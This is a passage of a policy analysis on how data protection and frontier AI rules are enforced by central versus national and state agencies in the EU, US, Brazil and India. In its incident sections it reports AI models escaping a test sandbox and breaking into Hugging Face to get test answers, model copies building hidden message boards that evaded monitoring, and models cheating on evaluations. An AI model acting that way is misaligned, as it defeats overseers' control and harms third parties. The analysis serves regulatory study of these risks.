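Regulators set priorities in much the same way. Europe's understaffed data protection authorities put complaints ahead of their own investigations, and each new duty makes them more likely to postpone older, less visible ones.

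Making information easier to find can help local officials even without more staff. Researchers working with India's Ministry of Rural Development built PayDash, a mobile app that showed local officials which wage payments needed their attention. This information was already in the government's system but was hard to find. Ford School's *Rethinking bureaucracy* reports that officials with the app processed payments faster, although the ministry had added no staff, money or incentives. An app like this saves time on a task that officials already want to do, and would help less in a town hall that has never listed its databases.

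### Why compliance is uneven

Money, skill and political will vary from place to place, which can explain why one town complies and its neighbour does not. The law and the central agency are the same for every local body in a country, so they cannot explain that difference by themselves. A badly written law or a missing agency is more useful for explaining why a whole country falls short.

Ireland's data protection authority illustrates a shortage of money, because its caseload is growing much faster than its funding. India's data protection board is evidence against money as the explanation, since it has a budget but no members. A country's wealth also does not predict whether it meets the AI Act's deadlines. B.T. reported that Denmark, one of the richest countries in the EU, had still not named a supervisor for the newly applicable rules in August 2026. Cyprus and Lithuania had already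 designated their authorities by then.

Evidence from Brazil offers some support for skill as an explanation. The federal audit court, TCU (2025), found that 48 federal bodies, or 12.4 percent of those it examined, had not appointed a data protection officer. TCE-RS's *Relatorio de Levantamento LGPD* found the same for 395 of 477 municipalities, or 83 percent, in its survey of Rio Grande do Sul. Appointing an officer can cost almost nothing, so money alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Many small towns lack the lawyers with knowledge of the law that federal bodies usually have.

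But skill does not guarantee compliance. TCU also found that about a fifth of the federal bodies had no information security policy, although a decree requires one, and that 250 of them had not standardised how they report security incidents. Gujarat's pollution auditors had the skill to report honestly before the reform, but no reason to do so.

Some of the best evidence concerns political will, though it comes from outside data protection. *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development* studied India's rural employment programme in nearly half a million villages. In some places, an administrative area overlaps several electoral districts, so its official answers to several politicians. The programme ran substantially better where officials answered to only one. When several politicians oversee the same official, none gets all the credit for a working programme, and each can leave the effort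 to the others. The study also used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a dividing line, to check that other features of the villages did not explain the difference.

This helps explain why the will to protect data is often weak. Villagers notice when they get work and wages, and may reward the politician responsible, but they don't notice a breach that a careful official prevented. The Oakland case is evidence that weak will does not fully explain failure, because local leaders seemed to want the project and it stalled anyway.

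Rule design affected how much work regulators had to do. The EU's 1995 data protection directive required organisations to register. The GDPR dropped that requirement and instead gave them legal roles such as "controller" or "main establishment". Companies can dispute these roles, and Dixon, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues*, says they have done so "in almost every big case". A regulator can spend months establishing which company is responsible before it looks at what that company did. China's filing rule avoids this because a company must identify itself before launching a chatbot.

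Differences in wording cannot explain why member states implemented the AI Act so unevenly. All 27 had the same deadline and the same instructions for naming their authorities, but by June 2026 some had named both required kinds and others neither. Better wording might have helped all of them, but Lithuania and Estonia had the same text and still got different results. Germany's regulators also reached different conclusions about the same Microsoft contract under the same law.

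The lack of a central agency matters most in Indonesia, where several parts of the data protection law cannot work without one. But having an agency is not enough. In Brazil, most municipalities in Rio Grande do Sul still had a low rating five years after the country's agency opened.

A small central agency can do more when it has few companies to watch. The European Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, as Stan reported. But by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Checking the answers is harder than asking the questions, and the Commission may still lack the people to do it, but an agency of 36 could not even question 5,500 municipalities.

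None of the five explanations fits every case, but a combination fits most of them. Local bodies and companies tend to comply when they have the staff to do what the rule requires and someone will notice if they don't. Brazilian town halls often lack both the staff and the scrutiny. Ireland's regulator is under constant scrutiny but short of staff. The factories in Surat's emissions market could already run their monitors, but began doing so reliably only once missing readings cost them money.

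### Successes that attract no attention

This pattern comes from a small number of cases, most of which became known because a breach, lawsuit or death led to records and news reports. Researchers can find almost nothing about a town that keeps good backups and has no such incident.

When failures become public more often than successes, the known cases can greatly overstate how often local offices fail. Suppose 900 of 1,000 offices do their job well. If half of the failures become public but only one success in a hundred does, readers will hear of 50 failures and nine successes. About 85 percent of the known cases will be failures, although only 10 percent of the offices are failing.

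Surveys avoid this problem because they count every body that answers. The Rio Grande do Sul survey leaves little doubt that low compliance is normal there, at least on paper. It also found about 14 municipalities with a high rating, but the audit court has not named them. Comparing them with neighbours of similar size and income could reveal whether they had a shared office, a good supplier or just one determined official. This would probably help other towns more than another count of municipalities that fail to comply.

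There are also too few cases to separate the explanations. Ireland, Brazil and Indonesia differ all at once in wealth, legal system, size and the role of their local bodies. Their laws are not independent either, since Brazil's resembles the GDPR in many ways. The failures can't be used to rank the countries, because a complaint that takes four years, a low score on a questionnaire and a contaminated medicine have no common unit.

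Most of the results also concern procedures rather than harm. Academic work on the GDPR is of limited help because most of it analyses the legal text and relatively little measures the law's effects.

Failures by local bodies also don't show that a central body would have done better. The Surabaya attack disabled systems that many regions had moved to a national data centre for safety. To make a fair comparison, a government would have to give the same task to a central agency in some places and to local offices in others, preferably by lottery. None of the governments in these cases has tried that for data protection or AI.

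## Which frontier AI duties can rest on local agencies

An inspector who knows hospitals can check how a clinic uses an AI model even if they cannot test the model. Other duties in frontier AI law differ just as much in what a supervisor needs to enforce them. In the table, "local agency" means a national authority in the EU or a state office in the United States.

| Duty | Skill the supervisor needs | Access | Speed | Who supervises it in the EU | Could a local agency do it? |
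|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Clerks to check that it exists, specialists to judge it | Published text, then internal records | Months | AI Office | With help |
| Model evaluation | Engineers who can attack a model | The model, sometimes without its safeguards | Weeks, ideally before release | AI Office | No |
| Security of model weights | Security engineers | The developer's networks and data centres | Months for checks, hours in a theft | AI Office | No |
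| Incident reporting | Little to receive a report, a lot to investigate it | Logs, staff and the model | Hours or days | AI Office for models, national authorities for high-risk systems | With help |
| Checks on deployers | Knowledge of the workplace and its laws | Premises and staff | Months | Mostly national authorities | Yes, for most uses |
| Complaints | Local languages and law | The person complaining | Days to sort them | AI Office for the systems it supervises, national authorities for the rest | Alone to receive them, with help to resolve them |

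The answers in the last column follow from what each task involves. No government has tested them by giving the same duty to both levels.

### Risk frameworks, evaluations and security

In a risk framework, a developer explains which dangers it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. A clerk can confirm in a few minutes that a developer has published one. But if the developer promises to delay any model that gives attackers "substantial" help, an official judging that promise has to know how much help is substantial and whether the developer's tests would detect it. Most local agencies would have to borrow an expert to make that judgment.

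The AI Office reduces its workload with a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to ask other companies for more information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). This is a sensible use of scarce staff, provided that officials still check whether signatories keep their promises.

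Evaluating a model is much harder. The AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it, but those experts need to recognise when a model is cheating. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that models often cheated on its hardest tasks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to update a web app and instead took a screenshot of a fake version. An inexperienced evaluator might have recorded that as a success.

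A local office could also cause an accident by testing how well a model can attack computers, because this may require switching off the model's safeguards. OpenAI ran such a test with safeguards off in July 2026 and lost control of it, although the company has far more engineers than any provincial office. Local officials can safely run simpler tests, such as the written questions China uses for chatbots. An Estonian authority may be the best judge of how a model answers in Estonian.

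Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. To check how well a company protects its weights, inspectors need to understand its networks and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and to see its defences in detail. Each agency that keeps a copy of those details gives thieves another place to steal them from, which is a good reason to involve few agencies. Local police could still investigate a burglary at a data centre.

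### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. The models were in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access.

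According to Arnold and Llerena, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models did not steal any customer data.

OpenAI staff also said at a security conference on 5 August that several copies of the model had turned an internal software tool into a message board, where they shared methods of attack. OpenAI reset the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Küsters reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the company's monitoring system missed this behaviour, which came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, like the one in New York's new law, is of little use if a company takes two months to notice them.

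Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the break-in. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a corporate blog post. But *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that Commission officials told Reuters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before going public. (Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during tests.) Both accounts could be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament.

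It is less clear whether the companies had to tell anyone about the break-in. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. However, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes that the reporting duty probably does not cover the break-in, because the test was internal and the model unreleased.

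Others disagree. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The commentator Farrell, whose argument appears in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, reads the Act as covering a model's whole life, including training, if the developer plans to sell it in the EU.

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the break-in strengthens the case for a duty to report. Stan calls the model OpenAI's flagship, so it was presumably already on sale, and an exemption for pre-release testing fits it poorly. An accident that involved only unreleased models would be a harder case. Unreleased models may be a company's most capable, so the exemption could cover the most dangerous ones. Küsters points out that independent accident investigators in aviation examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

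The Commission has since asked both companies about the incidents. It first judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests suggest that the Commission thinks the Act covers at least part of what happened, although it could defend an information request in court much more easily than a fine.

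Later incidents raised similar doubts. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. OpenAI did file a report on a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived.

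A secure inbox and someone on call at weekends would be enough for a local agency to receive reports like these. To investigate one, the agency would have to find out how good the sandbox was, what instructions the models had received and how long the company took to notice the escape. For that, it would need the company's logs and people who can interpret them.

### The AI Office's staff and first actions

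The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Office did not write to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI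 labs to detail security practices* (2026).

The European Commission's AI Office was small but started quickly. Stan reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff on 28 July, and two days later Soares quoted a Commission official who put the AI safety team at 38. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had already told a member of parliament that the unit had more than 40. Uuk noted that the New York Times gave a figure of about 40 in September.

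These counts probably differ because people join and leave, or because only some include temporary staff. For most purposes, the unit has about 40 people. Another 34 work on regulation and compliance, and the whole Office has 145.

Reports of new staff conflict. At the end of July, McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed 38 extra posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* also reports that the Commission expects about 40 new posts in 2027. So the extra staff had most likely not started work when enforcement began.

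Spreading the 40 specialists evenly over the 27 member states would give each country about one and a half. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If each specialist knew only one of these subjects well, most countries would have nobody for at least two of them. If Germany then divided its share among its sixteen states, each would get less than a tenth of one specialist's time.

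The combined staff of 40 is far below the minimum of 160 that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warns against devoting all resources to cyberattacks and loss of control because the Office should also examine risks to fundamental rights. National authorities could take on some of that work, since they already supervise many of the employers and public offices where discrimination occurs.

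Central offices can have trouble hiring too. In autumn 2025, AI Office jobs paid between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than a million. Only EU citizens could apply, and hiring took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* contrasts this with the UK's AI Security Institute, which could pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. The institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025.

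The British institute also had an advantage with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The institute published its tests of the model within six days, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter, although it had no legal power to demand access. EU institutions were still pressing Anthropic for access. The company declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic later offered the agency access. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to models, but it still needs people who can use that access.

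American pressure could weaken the Commission's will to enforce the rules. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. A small member state would find such a threat even harder to resist, which is a good argument for central enforcement.

### Where the EU still needs national and local bodies

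Under the revised Article 75, the AI Office supervises the chatbots that model developers build themselves, but national authorities still supervise most systems that other companies build on those models. If a start-up's hiring tool rejects women because of a fault in the underlying model, a national authority may find the discrimination but be unable to see its cause. The start-up can report the model's developer to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes as confidential, but it may still hesitate because its product depends on that developer.

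Incident reports also go to different places. Developers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities (DLA Piper, 2025), while developers of the most capable models report to the AI Office. If a fault in one model causes a single accident in each of the 27 member states, each national authority sees one isolated case, and only someone who sees all 27 can recognise the pattern. The AI Office therefore depends on national authorities to pass on their reports promptly, but in June 2026 six countries had not designated any such authority.

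Models that people can download are even harder to supervise from Brussels. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers. The AI Office can fine the developer or order it to stop distributing the model, but it cannot recall the copies, and the developer cannot see how people use them or switch them off. If a clinic uses one to sort patients, a visiting inspector or a patient who complains may be the first outsider to find out. If a criminal uses one, the police have to find the computer. It is therefore especially important to evaluate such models before release, which is a task for the centre.

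The AI Act also exempts national security, as CFG's *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) notes. When an intelligence service uses a frontier model, only its own country's courts, parliament and oversight bodies can check what it does. The AI Office can supervise the company that sells the model but not the intelligence service that uses it. Some countries have much weaker oversight than others, and nothing in the Act allows the EU to compensate for that weakness.

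Complaints need a local office because someone who gets a harmful answer from a chatbot in a shop's app cannot be expected to know who built the model or who supervises the app. The AI Office has an online complaint tool for the systems it supervises, but the person may first turn to an authority that works in their own language. A local agency should therefore accept every complaint and forward those that belong elsewhere. Reports from AI company employees, however, may contain technical secrets and could expose the sender, so they should go straight to the AI Office, which has a separate tool for them.

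### Frontier laws in California and New York

California and New York have written their own frontier AI laws, so the same level of government makes the rules and enforces them. By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

| Law | Status in December 2026 |
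|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration open since 10 November 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 |

New York's law has the same computing threshold as California's. Developers of models above it must publish transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

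These duties suit a state office fairly well, because officials can check registrations and filing dates without testing a model. New York is hiring the staff it needs, but it started late. The office that runs the register got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate AI unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

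New York's fines are small for large AI companies. A first violation costs up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005 percent of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3 percent would be $600 million. The New York fine gives such a company little reason to obey the law, though it might still do so to protect its reputation.

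The definition of a reportable incident is a more serious weakness. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, which has four categories. Arnold and Llerena found that three of these require actual harm, such as an injury, and the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

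California's law was already in effect in July, though it may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. OpenAI's models got around their restrictions, but it is unclear whether they tried to hide this, and the last condition for mandatory reporting is even harder to meet. If OpenAI had reported the break-in, the law would have required little more than the date and a short summary. To know whether an incident meets the reporting conditions, the state would often need the information that a report is supposed to provide.

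New York also exempts the reports from its public records law. This keeps descriptions of unrepaired flaws from attackers but prevents outsiders from checking whether the office acts on the reports. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting how officials can share companies' assessments of models the companies use internally. A warning about a model that could attack power stations is of limited use if the office receiving it cannot pass it on to national security agencies.

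States often lack the expertise and authority to deal with such threats. The federal government has stronger powers, and Bertuzzi reports that it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model based on Mythos because of concerns about its hacking abilities. States can still act when the federal government does not. Alabama, for example, opened an investigation after the incidents of summer 2026, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). State laws are a useful backup, though Congress could override them.

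### Remedies for weak agencies

Several of the usual remedies could help a small office with the work it can do, but none would enable it to evaluate a frontier model by itself.

A shared reporting portal is probably the cheapest option. From 2027, a developer may have to report one serious incident separately to California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a standard template for model incidents and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies somewhat more willing to report.

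But a portal does not make anyone read the reports or notice which ones are missing. India had a national portal for medicines, and nobody acted when the company that made the contaminated cough syrup was missing from it. A portal would work best if one office had to compare the reports with a list of known developers and ask those that had not reported whether they had anything to report. A portal full of reports about unrepaired flaws would also attract hackers.

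Pooling experts is a good way to give small agencies occasional help. The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who support both the AI Office and the national authorities. The Commission also plans to hire specialist AI safety firms, according to Bertuzzi. Like the data protection authorities' pool, these experts will probably help more with shared tools than with live investigations.

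A shared pool of experts is most likely to fail in an emergency. If one model causes problems across the EU, all 27 countries will want the same experts in the same week, and many of those experts will have other jobs. Some may also have worked for the company under investigation. The AI Office therefore needs enough permanent staff to handle the first days of a crisis, and the pool can help with less urgent questions.

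Independent auditors paid by a central body have the best experimental support, from the pollution trial in Gujarat. AI evaluators often lack agreed measurement methods, so it would be safer to start with investigations after an incident. Two teams may disagree about what a model could do in the future, but they can often determine from logs whether it left its sandbox and when the company noticed. Arnold and Llerena also think outside auditors are well suited to this kind of fact-finding.

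The few qualified auditors depend on developers for access to models. An auditor that embarrasses a company may lose that access even if a government paid for the audit. The central body should therefore guarantee access by law as well as pay for audits.

Central takeover is the strongest remedy when a local body does nothing, but neither India nor China offers a direct test of it. India's drug regulator had no power to cancel the cough syrup maker's licence, and China's internet regulator routinely decides on every new chatbot, not just when a local body fails to act.

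A central takeover of a failing authority's work can also fail if the centre has too few staff. The AI Office could hardly inspect hiring software throughout Belgium with the staff it has now. Governments might also neglect their own authorities if they expected Brussels to do the work for free. Charging them for the takeover would make this less likely. A takeover should be triggered by something easy to verify, such as a missed deadline or a year without inspections, because a government could dispute a vague finding of poor quality for years.

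The evidence is weakest for tying funding to staffing. The centre would pay a grant for each specialist post that a local agency had filled, so a government could not collect the money and leave the post empty. The idea addresses a real problem, since the data protection bodies of India and Ireland have left money unspent. But an agency could claim the grant by giving an existing official a new title. The weakest agencies might also lose the grant because they could not find anyone to hire.

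Grants would not create more specialists either. According to Transformer, at least two people had left the AI Office for the UK's AI Security Institute by autumn 2025. If 27 national authorities received new money, they would compete for the same specialists. One grant for a team shared by Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania would be more useful than three grants for one specialist each, because the team could cover several subjects and keep working when someone left.
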